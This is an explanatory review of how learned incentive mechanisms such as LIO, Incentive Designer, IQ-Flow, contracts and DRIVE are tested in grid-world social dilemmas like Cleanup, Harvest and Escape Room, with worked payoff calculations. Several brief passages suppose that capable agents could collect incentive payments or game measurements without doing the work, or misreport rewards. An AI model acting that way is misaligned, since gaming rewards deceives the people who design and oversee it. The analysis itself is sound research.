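# Testing learned incentive mechanisms in sequential social dilemma games

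## What these games are and what is tested in them

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) gives an example from Eugene, Oregon, where the authorities asked residents to cycle or walk during pollution alerts. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, and a cyclist breathes everybody else's exhaust, so each resident does best to drive, but the whole town suffers when everyone does.

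A sequential social dilemma is a game with this structure that players play over many steps, usually in a small two-dimensional grid world with apples to collect. The players are mostly AI agents that learn by reinforcement learning, which means they receive numerical rewards for their actions and shift towards whatever brought more reward. Without intervention, they often learn to act in ways that harm one another. Researchers therefore use the games to test learned incentive mechanisms, which are learned rules that give players additional rewards to change how they behave. The value of such a test depends on how far its result holds for other agents and settings.

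### From a single choice to a course of action

The standard model of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, once and at the same time, to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If one cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets more by defecting whatever the other does, with 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect for this reason, each gets 1 when they could each have had 3.

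In this model, cooperating is a single act. Leibo and colleagues pointed out that real-life cooperation is rarely like that. People who share a fishery, for example, cooperate over months and to varying degrees. They see only part of what the others are doing, and they adjust when they notice a neighbour starting to overfish. "Cooperative" then describes a way of behaving, which a person also has to learn to carry out.

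Researchers capture this with Markov games. A Markov game has a set of possible states (where everyone stands, which apples have grown). At every step each player picks an action, and the next state and each player's reward depend on the current state, the actions and partly on chance. The prisoner's dilemma is a Markov game with only one state. Most of the games discussed here are partially observable, meaning a player sees only its surroundings. In the 2017 games, the view reached 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. A policy is a player's rule for choosing an action, or probabilities over actions, based on what it sees. An episode is one run of the game from start to reset, often 1,000 steps. A player's return is its total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

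The players in most of these experiments are independent learners. Each trains only on its own reward and treats the other players as part of the environment, so when another agent learns, the way the environment works appears to change slowly. No agent reasons about what another is learning. Leibo and colleagues made this simplifying assumption to make the learning tractable, and described it as a kind of bounded rationality.

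Two of these games are Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering, two players collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes the other from the map for a while after two hits. Firing earns no reward, but removing the rival leaves the apples to the shooter. Over 40 million steps of training, agents became aggressive where apples were scarce and removal lasted a long time, and stayed fairly peaceful where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, where the selfish choice is to hunt alone, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward if both wolves are nearby.

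Leibo and colleagues then represented these games as one-shot choices. They took policies trained in conditions favouring cooperation and policies trained in conditions favouring defection, played them against each other, and entered the average returns in a two-by-two table. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, and some settings of Wolfpack also gave prisoner's dilemmas, so the two games can be the same type of dilemma when reduced to one-shot choices.

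Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, because the games differ in which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, defecting is harder because hitting a moving rival with a beam takes skill, while picking apples in peace takes hardly any. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder because hunting together takes coordination. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily in both games. The networks were tiny, by default two hidden layers of 32 units, so these results do not establish a general law of behaviour. But they are evidence against assuming that more capable agents will always cooperate more, or always less.

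### Providing and holding back

Most later work uses two kinds of dilemma. In a public goods dilemma, a player must make a personal sacrifice to provide something everyone shares. In a commons dilemma, a player is tempted by a personal gain that depletes something everyone shares. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) presented one game of each kind. In Cleanup, the public goods game, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, the commons game, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Ordinary selfish learners fail in both. The games are "intertemporal" because the selfish act benefits the player immediately but does its damage later.

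Harvest descends from a commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017). A single agent, alone on the map, learned to harvest sustainably, so lack of skill does not explain why a group failed to. At first the group's members wandered at random and the apples stayed plentiful. From about the 900th episode they were so good at harvesting that they stripped the map roughly halfway through each episode, and at the low point they collected fewer than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. Returns recovered only after the agents learned to knock one another out of the game with a beam, which raised the total harvest by reducing the number of agents harvesting rather than through cooperation.

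The kind of dilemma also affects which remedy works. Hughes and colleagues gave agents a built-in dislike of unequal rewards. A dislike of being ahead of the others, a crude model of guilt, worked well in Cleanup, where two agents in groups of five such agents took to cleaning consistently, but it helped only a little in Harvest. A dislike of being behind, a crude model of envy, did far better in Harvest because envious agents fined the others for overharvesting, and one such agent in five was enough. Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by the way agents cooperate in each game. Cleaning is a definite act that reliably produces apples for others, while cooperation in Harvest means holding back, and its value changes from moment to moment with the arrangement of the apples.

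The same difference is likely to affect incentive mechanisms. Rewarding an agent for cleaning in Cleanup is easy, but it is much less clear when to reward one for leaving an apple alone in Harvest. Success in Cleanup is therefore rather weak evidence that a mechanism will work in Harvest.

### Two levels of learning

Dawes describes changing the payoffs as the simplest proposal for getting people to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma above, any payment larger than 1 for cooperating means that a player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Dawes also notes that rewards and policing use resources, sometimes more than the cooperation is worth, and tend to give people a motive to get around the rules.

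A grid world can have thousands of possible situations, too many to look up the right incentive for each in a table, so researchers have a computer learn it. This creates two nested learning problems. The recipients, the players whose rewards the mechanism changes, learn policies that maximise their own reward plus the incentive, while the mechanism learns which incentives to add. A central designer who is not a player may give the incentives, aiming to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. The players may also give incentives to each other, as in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), where each giver aims to maximise its own reward from the game.

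*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning, which is used for other agents, is poorly suited to training the mechanism. A payment affects the group's reward from the game only indirectly, by changing what the recipients learn and therefore how they play later. Yang and colleagues give an example with two agents, one of which must pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door. Suppose the agent at the door pays the other 2 for pulling. The payment changes the other's habits only after many updates, spread over many episodes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with what follows in the same episode. The payer may therefore receive no learning signal that its payment helped.

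The remedy in this line of work is to build the recipients' learning into the calculation. In the 2020 method and its successor with a central designer, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, training repeats a short cycle. The agents play under the current incentives and update their policies. They play again with the new policies, and the mechanism adjusts its payments according to how that second round went. Write η for the adjustable numbers in the incentive rule, θᵢ for the policy of recipient *i* after its update, and *W* for whatever the mechanism is trying to raise. Leaving aside the cost of the payments, the mechanism moves η in the direction given by

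d*W*/dη = Σᵢ (dθᵢ/dη) · (d*W*/dθᵢ).

The factor dθᵢ/dη measures how a change in the payments affects what recipient *i* learns, and d*W*/dθᵢ measures how that change in behaviour affects the outcome. Computing dθᵢ/dη requires knowing or estimating how the recipient learns.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem bilevel optimisation, and *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses that framing for coordinating independent agents. In principle, a set of incentives should be judged only after the recipients have finished learning under it. That would take far too long, so Yang and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, adjust the incentives while the recipients are still learning.

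Baumann and colleagues tested an early version of the planner on pairs of simple learners, each with a single number that set its probability of cooperating. The learners, which tended to defect on their own, came to cooperate when the planner was present. In some games they kept cooperating after the researchers switched the planner off, but in others cooperation required continued intervention. A high level of cooperation during training doesn't show which of these will happen, and the difference matters to anyone who would have to keep paying for the incentives.

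### The games since 2017

Gathering, Wolfpack, the commons game and the Coin Game date from 2017. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists the Coin Game among the commonly used environments. A player in this game gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Cleanup and Harvest followed in 2018, and Yang and colleagues added Escape Room, the game with the lever and the door, in 2020.

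In much of this work, researchers trained a group of agents together and then reported how that same group did. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite that instead tests agents with players they have never met. Each test, called a scenario, places these players in a game world the agents know from training, called a substrate. The first release had over 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 250 scenarios on over 50 substrates, including Cleanup and several versions of Harvest.

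Training in Melting Pot could require more than 1,000 processors, according to *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The SocialJax suite runs nine dilemma environments on graphics chips and trains at least 50 times faster than a standard Melting Pot set-up. This speed matters for incentive mechanisms because a mechanism can learn only while its recipients are learning.

The players have also been changing as researchers bring in language models. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) keeps Gathering and Cleanup but has language models write the policies. *CoopEval* (2026) tests language-model agents in simpler dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and describes itself as part of a line of work going back to Robert Axelrod's 1980 computer tournaments. It found only two benchmarks for multi-agent systems among the hundreds on public leaderboards in April 2026.

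*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) presents the newest suite. Eight language models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, played versions of Cleanup and Harvest whose rules they had to discover over five trials, keeping notes between trials. Discovering the rules often raised their returns but did not reliably sustain cooperation, and in the Harvest version every team eventually exhausted the apples. Better players still face these dilemmas, so it makes sense to ask what an incentive mechanism would do for them.

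### What a test may be asked to support

The narrowest claim is that the mechanism works for the particular learners and game tested. To support it, researchers train recipients with and without the mechanism and compare what the group earns. They repeat the training several times because results vary between runs. The 2022 study by Yang and colleagues, for instance, used eight runs per method in Escape Room and ten in Cleanup.

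A claim that the mechanism also works for new partners or in changed games needs its own test. Leibo and colleagues observe in the Melting Pot paper that a policy that does well with a fixed set of partners can become useless when the partners change. Agapiou and colleagues warn that without tests on strangers, researchers may mistake agents' overfitting to one another for progress. Both were writing about agents, but an incentive rule learned with one set of recipients may also fit only those recipients' habits. To check this, researchers can freeze the rule after training and apply it to new recipients or on a new map.

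Outside the laboratory, it would matter most whether the mechanism works among capable AI agents like those that now play in OpenSocialJax. Yang and colleagues (2022) came close to claiming that it would. They expected AI systems in real markets and infrastructure to rely on reinforcement learning for long-term goals, and so to be "ontologically equivalent" to the agents in their simulations.

The equivalence fails on how agents adapt, which the method depends on, although it was a reasonable guess at the time and reinforcement learning does play a part in training today's models. The mechanism in the 2022 study works by anticipating small updates to a recipient's policy. The language models in *OpenSocialJax* adapt during play by rewriting their notes, in which they discuss the dilemma explicitly. They can presumably also reason about the payment, including how to collect it without doing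 the work.

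## Stating what the mechanism sees, pays and assumes

Before training an incentive mechanism, researchers decide what information it receives, how much it can pay and how it predicts the recipients' response. These choices limit what a good score can show. For example, if a mechanism reads its recipients' parameters, a good score is weak evidence that it would work on recipients whose parameters are hidden. A test should begin with a written statement of who pays, where the payment comes from, how large it can be, which actions it depends on, how recipients are assumed to learn, and whether they can refuse the payment.

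Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a 2020 method in which players reward one another, is the best starting point because several later designs modify it.

### LIO step by step

A LIO player has a policy that chooses its moves and an incentive function, a second neural network, that chooses its payments to the other players. The incentive function takes in what the player observes and the actions all the other players have just chosen, and outputs one payment for each of them.

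First, the players play an episode with payments. At each step, recipient *j* receives

*R*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ + Σᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ(*o*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ).

Here *r*ⱼ is player *j*'s reward from the game, and *p*ᵢⱼ is what player *i* pays *j*. The sum runs over all players except *j*. Each payment depends on player *i*'s observation *o*ᵢ, the actions *a*₋ᵢ of everyone except *i*, and the adjustable parameters ηᵢ of *i*'s incentive function.

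Second, each recipient updates its policy from that episode. In the simplest version,

θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + β Σₜ *G*ⱼₜ ∇log πⱼ(*a*ⱼₜ | *o*ⱼₜ).

The policy's parameters are θⱼ before the update and θ̂ⱼ after it. πⱼ(*a*ⱼₜ | *o*ⱼₜ) is the probability the policy gave the action it took at step *t*, and ∇log πⱼ is the direction of parameter change that makes that action more likely. *G*ⱼₜ is the total of game rewards and payments from step *t* to the end of the episode, with later ones counting slightly less, and the learning rate β scales the change. Payments influence the recipient only through these totals.

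Third, the players play a fresh episode with their updated policies. Fourth, each payer adjusts its incentive function to raise

*J*ᵢ = E[Σₜ γᵗ *r̂*ᵢₜ] − α *L*ᵢ, where *L*ᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ Σⱼ |*p*ᵢⱼₜ|.

The first term is the reward *r̂*ᵢ that the payer can expect from the game itself in the fresh episode. The discount factor for later rewards, γ, is 0.99 in these experiments. *L*ᵢ is the total the payer gave in the first episode, and the cost coefficient α sets how much that total counts against the payer.

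To find out which way to adjust ηᵢ, the payer uses the two-factor formula from the previous section, with its own reward as the outcome. The update rule in the second step supplies the first factor:

dθ̂ⱼ/dηᵢ = β Σₜ ∇log πⱼ(*a*ⱼₜ | *o*ⱼₜ) · d*G*ⱼₜ/dηᵢ.

A higher payment for an action raises the total that follows it, which strengthens the push towards that action. The fresh episode supplies the second factor. Yang and colleagues also tried using a single episode for both factors. That version earned less for the payer, had more variable results, and paid more than necessary.

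### A case with two numbers

The prisoner's dilemma shows the whole process in miniature. In the 2020 paper, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors −2 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Defecting therefore gains a player exactly 1 whatever the other does, as in the payoffs given earlier. Suppose the payer gives *p*C for cooperation and *p*D for defection. Each update then changes the recipient's probability of cooperating by an amount proportional to

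*p*C − *p*D − 1.

The recipient moves towards cooperation only once the payment for cooperating exceeds the payment for defecting by more than 1. Paying equally for both has no effect. The payer gains 2 whenever the recipient cooperates, whether or not the payer itself cooperates, so its updates keep raising *p*C and lowering *p*D. From this, Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO players end up cooperating.

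The proof and its accompanying experiment set α to zero, so payments cost the payer nothing. That hardly matters here, because a payer charged in full would still gain by giving slightly more than 1 for a benefit of 2. It matters more that each payer pursues only its own reward. When one LIO player was paired with an ordinary learner, the learner came to cooperate and the LIO player defected. Their joint reward was close to −3, between the −4 of mutual defection and the −2 of mutual cooperation. The paper leaves open how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others.

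### What LIO has to know

In its basic form, LIO needs the recipients' parameters and the rule by which they are updated. A decentralised version needs neither, because the agent giving incentives fits a model to each recipient's observed behaviour and works out how that model would learn from an incentive. To do this, the agent must know the recipient's observations and rewards, and must assume that the recipient learns by reinforcement learning.

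Yang and colleagues argue that these requirements are met wherever paying others is feasible, because a rational payer would need the same information. This seems too strong, since an employer can pay by the piece without knowing what an hour of free time is worth to the worker.

LIO makes two further assumptions. It looks only one update ahead, so it ignores how a payment affects a recipient over a longer stretch of learning. It also depends on recipients continuing to experiment, since an agent that never tries to clean can't learn from a payment for cleaning. The researchers therefore made every agent act at random some of the time. For LIO in the three-player Escape Room, the rate of random actions fell during training but never below 30 per cent.

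The incentive function's observations also determine which actions it can reward by mistake. In Cleanup, it received an image of the map and a list of which players had fired their cleaning beam, but no direct signal of whether a beam had hit any waste. Yang and colleagues tested a trained incentive-giving agent at intervals against three scripted partners: one cleaned, one fired and missed, and one moved about in the river without cleaning. At 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the agent gave clearly larger rewards for successful cleaning than for misses. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses, probably because its real partner had become a reliable cleaner by then and training no longer provided examples of the difference. A recipient seeking unearned rewards could have exploited this, but the recipient in training had no such aim.

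### The cost coefficient and the cap

The word "payment" is misleading for LIO because paying does not change the payer's game reward. The recipient's reward goes up, and the cost appears only in the objective of the payer's incentive function. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy should not be penalised for payments it does not choose. That is a reasonable way to assign credit during learning, but it allows a payment to be worth far more to the recipient than it costs the payer. In Cleanup, the cost was weighted by α = 0.0001, so the largest possible payment of 2 was worth two apples to the recipient and counted as 0.0002 of an apple against the payer.

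Such a small coefficient helps keep the mechanism from shutting down early in training. The cost of a payment is known at once, but its benefit comes episodes later. An untrained incentive function typically pays similar amounts for every action, which, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, gives the recipient no reason to change. The first updates therefore give the payer a clear signal that payments are costly and almost none that they are useful. If α is large, training drives all payments to zero before the recipients have learned anything from them. The payer then gets no evidence that payments could work, so they stay at zero.

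When α is zero, nothing discourages useless payments. The payer can keep rewarding actions that don't benefit it, or players who would have done the same for free. The collective return excludes incentives, so a mechanism can score very well while paying far more than it needs to. A report of the collective return should therefore also give the total paid.

Yang and colleagues found that values of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked for the cost coefficient α, which they described as sensitive. In Escape Room they set α to 1 but gave the cost its own optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network, with a learning rate a tenth of that for the rest of the objective. This also makes the cost affect the network more slowly than the benefit does. They suggest adapting the coefficient during training, but used fixed values in their experiments. Anyone running such a test in a new game will probably have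 to search for the value again, and should report the settings that failed.

Setting the cap on payments also requires knowledge of the game, because the researcher must know roughly how much reward an agent loses by cooperating. LIO's incentive function outputs a value between 0 and a maximum, which Yang and colleagues set at 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup so that a payment could outweigh that loss. Because payments cannot be negative, LIO cannot fine agents and can discourage an action only by paying for the alternatives.

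A fixed cap ties the mechanism to one scale of rewards. If a researcher multiplied every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by four, the dilemma would be the same, but the temptation to defect would rise from 1 to 4, and no payment under a cap of 3 could overcome it. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) report a similar weakness in LIO, which cooperated well under the original payoffs but less well when they rescaled them. They attribute the decline to LIO having learned payments of a particular absolute size.

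### A central designer

In Incentive Designer, the 2022 method, a central designer makes the payments rather than the players. The designer's objective is the sum of all players' game rewards minus the cost of the incentives. The four steps are the same as in LIO, and the recipients update once for each update by the designer.

The designer sees the whole map, and in Cleanup it also sees which players fired their beam. It sets one payment for each type of action, and any player who takes that type of action receives it. In Cleanup the types are firing the beam, collecting an apple and everything else. Setting payments by action type keeps the network small when the group is large, but the designer cannot offer one player more than another for the same action at the same moment. In Escape Room each payment lies between 0 and 2, a range Yang and colleagues chose because they knew that anything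 over 1 was enough to make up for the penalty for pulling the lever.

As in basic LIO, the designer has access to the recipients' parameters and gradients. The 2022 paper notes that a model fitted to the recipients' behaviour could replace this access, but the experiments used the real parameters and gradients. In Cleanup, the two recipients also shared one set of parameters, so the designer was dealing with two copies of the same learner.

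The designer accounts for the cost of incentives more strictly than LIO does. During training, it has to treat this cost separately because it gives incentives in one episode and their effect appears in the next. The Escape Room tests, however, subtract all incentives from its score.

The same paper shows that early results can mislead when a designer adjusts incentives before the recipients have finished responding. In a simulated market economy, the designer set tax rates to maximise productivity multiplied by equality, and the simulation shared out the revenue equally. In one run, the designer soon set high taxes on the most skilled agents, which made incomes nearly equal and produced the run's highest score after about 1,300 episodes. The agents then learned that earning more was not worth the effort. Productivity fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900 and recovered after the designer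 changed the rates. Stopping at the early peak would have made the tax policy look better than it was.

### Learning from recorded play

The central mechanism in *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) estimates which action is best for a recipient under a given set of incentives, instead of trying to predict how the recipient will learn. It then changes the incentives until the recipient's best action is also best for the group.

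The mechanism stores what all the players observed, did and earned. It uses this record to estimate action values (*Q*), the total future reward expected after taking a particular action in a particular situation. It estimates three sets of values for each player: one for the player's game reward alone, one for that reward plus incentives, and one for the sum of all players' game rewards. In Cleanup, a player near a dirty river might earn the most by going to the orchard but help the group most by cleaning. The incentives should then rise until cleaning is also the best choice for the player.

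Write *a*ᶜ for the action that is best for the group, given what the others are doing. Leaving aside the optional cost terms, the mechanism lowers the loss

−*m* · log[exp *Q*(*a*ᶜ) / Σₐ exp *Q*(*a*)],

where *Q* is the player's value including incentives. The fraction is close to 1 when *a*ᶜ is clearly the player's best action, which makes the loss small. The switch *m* is 1 when the player's best action differs from *a*ᶜ and 0 when they already agree, so the mechanism stops raising a payment once it is large enough. To see how a change in incentives would alter *Q*, it simulates a series of updates to its own estimates, 20 in the experiments, and tests them on a separate part of the record. LIO differentiates through the recipient's learning at this point, whereas IQ-Flow differentiates through its own.

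Two cost terms are optional. One discourages incentives where a player's selfish choice already suits the group, and the other keeps payments from growing too large too early. The mechanism worked without them, but Guresti and colleagues got better results in Cleanup with both. The mechanism also learned to pay the apple collector nothing, while their version of Incentive Designer kept giving that player an unnecessary incentive.

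This approach is more likely to work with unfamiliar agents. If cooperation is each player's best choice under the incentives, any agent that pursues its reward competently has a reason to cooperate, however it learns. But the mechanism still needs everyone's observations, actions and rewards, and the quality of its estimates is limited by the record of play. In some Cleanup runs, performance fell late in training, when the recipients' policies became what Guresti and colleagues call "too disconnected from the mechanism". The researchers therefore reset the recipients every 1,000 episodes. The mechanism makes no formal assumption about how recipients learn, but its reported results in Cleanup depend partly on this schedule.

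### Gifts and contracts

The simplest alternative is to let players give each other reward as an ordinary action. Yang and colleagues compared LIO with this "give-reward" design. In one version, a player could send a fixed amount (they tried 1.1, 1.5 and 2), and in another it could choose any amount up to the cap. The giver lost what it gave, and it learned when to give through ordinary reinforcement learning.

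Such gifts, which other researchers call gifting, take effect with a delay and also have a commitment problem. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) cites a proof that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. For example, once one player has cleaned the river, the other does better by keeping its reward than by giving some away. LIO avoids this problem because its incentive function gives the reward automatically, and the giver's policy cannot withhold it.

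Christoffersen and colleagues make commitment explicit through contracts. Before the game starts, one player proposes a rule for transferring reward based on what happens during play. If all the other players accept, the rule binds everyone for the episode; otherwise, they play the original game. The transfers sum to zero, so any reward one player receives through them comes from other players.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, consider the effect of a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. A lone defector then gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, and a lone cooperator gets −3 + 1.5 = −1.5. Cooperating is better whatever the other player does, since it gives −1 instead of −1.5 against a cooperator and −1.5 instead of −2 against a defector. Both players therefore cooperate and get −1 each. Without the contract they would get −2 each, so both have a reason to sign.

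The paper proves a general result for games in which everyone observes everything and one player proposes the contract. If the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium in which the players also act in their own interest at every later point in the game maximises the total reward. However, the proposer can keep the whole gain. In the example, it could charge a signing fee of 1, leaving itself with 0 and the other player with −2, which is what the other player would get by refusing. The guarantee fails when more than one player can make proposals.

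In the grid worlds, the researchers wrote the form of the contract and let the agents set only the size of the payment. In Cleanup, the other players jointly pay a player between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of waste it removes. In Harvest, a player pays up to 10, divided equally among the other players, for taking an apple with fewer than four other apples within a radius of five. This contract avoids the difficulty of rewarding restraint by fining a specific act, overharvesting. It works because someone who understood the game decided what counts as overharvesting.

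Agents also have less freedom to refuse a contract in practice than the definition gives them. In the training method that Christoffersen and colleagues recommend, agents first learn to play under randomly chosen contracts that apply without anyone's acceptance. The researchers then fix that behaviour and train the agents to propose and accept contracts. In this phase, the acceptance probabilities of two randomly chosen players decide whether a contract passes, even in a group of eight. No agent can break a contract after signing it, because the transfer is built into the reward function.

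### Mechanisms since 2025

DRIVE, the method Altmann and colleagues propose, removes fixed payment sizes. An agent reports its latest reward to its neighbours if that reward was at least as high as it expected. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own average reward so far and sends back the difference. The reporting agent adds to its reward the lowest difference it receives, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it sent.

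Suppose a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma reports 0 and the cooperator's average is −3. The difference is −3, so the defector ends with −3 and the cooperator with 0. This swap makes cooperation the better choice for both. Transfers scale in proportion to the payoffs, so nobody has to choose a cap.

DRIVE needs no information about actions, which makes it easy to apply but less precise. Going by the formula, a player that stands idle in Cleanup and has a low average would receive the same compensation as one that cleans. The scheme relies on agents reporting their good rewards truthfully, but a selfish agent would gain by not reporting them. With more than two players, the transfers need not balance, because the reporting agent takes on only the lowest of its neighbours' answers while each neighbour receives its own compensation in full.

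*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) uses a learned reward function instead of payments. Two agents share an apple tree in a small game modelled on the Melting Pot version of Harvest. The researchers score recorded episodes by how well the group withstands and recovers from a disruption, based on apples eaten, apples left, equality and time between meals. They then fit a reward function that gives higher totals to the more resilient episodes, and train agents on it. A mixture of this function and the agents' own rewards reduced how often the resource collapsed. The method can be used only where the designer controls the agents' training, because an agent that belongs to someone else would keep its own reward.

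Other recent methods involve no payments. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) builds concern for others' future rewards into each agent and tests the result in Cleanup and Harvest. *Gossip Agents* (2026) uses reputation to sustain the apples in Harvest. In *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing*, Jin, Wei and Montana (2025) have agents send one another suggested actions, so no agent has to reveal its rewards or policy. The recipients' training rule makes them take the suggestions into account, so this method also assumes control over how they learn.

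### The assumptions side by side

The table covers the mechanisms that transfer or add reward during play. The caps are those in the published experiments.

| Mechanism | Who pays | Taken from a player's score? | Cap on one payment | Actions observed | Assumed about recipients' learning | Can recipients refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIO | Other players | No; a weighted cost in the payer's incentive objective | 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup | All others' actions; in Cleanup, who fired the beam | Gradient updates, with parameters known or estimated | No |
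| Incentive Designer | Central designer | No; counted against the designer | 2 in Escape Room | All actions; in Cleanup, who fired the beam | Gradient updates, with parameters known | No |
| IQ-Flow | Central designer | No | 2 in the matrix games | All actions, with all observations and rewards | No particular rule; recipients pursue reward | No |
| Give-reward actions | Other players | Yes, in full | 1.1, 1.5 or 2; or any amount up to 2 | Others' actions in Escape Room | Nothing | No |
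| Formal contracts | Players bound by the contract | Yes; transfers add up to zero | 0.2 per piece of waste in Cleanup, 10 per apple in Harvest | The acts named in the contract | Recipients learn what each contract is worth to them | Yes, before play |
| DRIVE | Neighbours | Yes; balanced between two players | None | None; only reported rewards | Any reinforcement learner that estimates future reward | No |

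The third column matters when comparing methods. In Cleanup, agents with give-reward actions lost the full amount of every gift from their own reward, while LIO's incentive function counted only one ten-thousandth of what it gave. Some of LIO's advantage over them could therefore come from this smaller deduction. A fairer test would deduct gifts at the same rate for both, or subtract all gifts from both scores afterwards.

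In every row that depends on actions, the simulator supplies those actions without error, so recipients can't pretend to have cleaned and payers don't have to check. Outside a simulation, somebody would have to measure the work, and capable agents could learn to score well on the measurement without doing the work.

The last column matters most for such agents, as one of Yang and colleagues' own experiments shows. In an unequal version of Escape Room, one agent could only pull the lever, for a reward of -1, or stay where it was, for 0, while a LIO player collected the reward at the door. LIO gave the lever-puller enough incentive at the start to form the habit, and later often gave it less than was needed to offset the penalty. The lever-puller kept pulling with an average reward below zero because by then it was experimenting too little to discover that standing still was better. An agent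 able to work this out would stop or demand a larger incentive.

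## Starting with a game that can be solved by hand: Escape Room

In a large grid world, researchers can only estimate the highest score a group could reach. If a mechanism doubles the apple harvest in Cleanup, the group might be near its limit or still far below it. If the mechanism fails, the cause might be a flaw in the idea, poor settings or a bug. A game small enough to solve on paper removes much of this doubt, because researchers can work out the highest total score and the smallest sufficient incentive before training any agents.

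### The threshold in the prisoner's dilemma

The simplest such game is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs that Yang and colleagues used in 2020, and payments of *p*C for cooperating and *p*D for defecting, a player receives:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 + *p*C | −3 + *p*C |
| Defect | 0 + *p*D | −2 + *p*D |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if −1 + *p*C > *p*D. Against a defector, it is better if −3 + *p*C > −2 + *p*D. Both conditions rearrange to

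*p*C − *p*D > 1.

Giving a reward of 1.5 for cooperating and nothing for defecting is therefore enough, while giving 3 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting is not, even though both rewards are larger. The same condition determines whether LIO's recipients shift toward cooperating or defecting, but here it follows from the payoffs alone, so it holds for any player that prefers more reward, however it learns.

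A tester can compare the learned payments with this threshold. Guresti and colleagues did so with IQ-Flow in a repeated version of the game where defecting also raises a player's payoff by 1. At intervals over 750 episodes, they added the mechanism's current payments to the payoffs. By the end, cooperating was the better choice whichever move the other player made, both in a single round and in the estimated total over later rounds. The result was the same in two related games, chicken and stag hunt. This comparison is better evidence than a high rate of cooperation, because learners that already cooperate can continue to do so when the payment is too small.

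### The rules and the best score

Escape Room adds more players and a division of labour. There are *N* players and three places: the start, a lever and a door. At each step, every player chooses where to be. The door opens only if at least *M* players are at the lever in that step. Anyone at the door then gets a reward of 10, and the episode ends. Pulling the lever carries a penalty of 1, as does moving anywhere while too few players are at the lever. Staying put carries no penalty. If nobody gets out, the episode ends after five steps. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023) classes the game as a public goods dilemma, since the players at the lever take a penalty to open a door that only the others can use.

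To find the best total, suppose that *k* players pull the lever and everyone else goes to the door in the same step. If *k* is at least *M*, the group earns

10(*N* − *k*) − *k* = 10*N* − 11*k*.

Each player at the lever beyond the required *M* lowers the group's total reward by 11, because that player gets −1 instead of 10 at the door. With fewer than *M* at the lever, nobody earns anything, and waiting brings no reward. The best number at the lever is therefore exactly *M*, with everyone else at the door, for a total of 10(*N* − *M*) − *M*.

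| Players (*N*) | Needed at the lever (*M*) | Best total | Best total minus a payment of 1 per lever-puller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 − 2 = 28 | 26 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 − 3 = 17 | 14 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 − 5 = 45 | 40 |

These sums also reveal errors in the published descriptions. The detailed rules in the 2020 paper penalize a move only when fewer than *M* players are at the lever. Taken literally, pulling the lever would carry no penalty in the step that opens the door, and two players could earn 10 instead of the 9 the paper reports. The penalty of 1 for pulling the lever must therefore apply in that step too. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) swaps the best totals for two and three players, giving 8 and 9 instead of 9 and 8. It helps to do this arithmetic before rebuilding the game from a paper.

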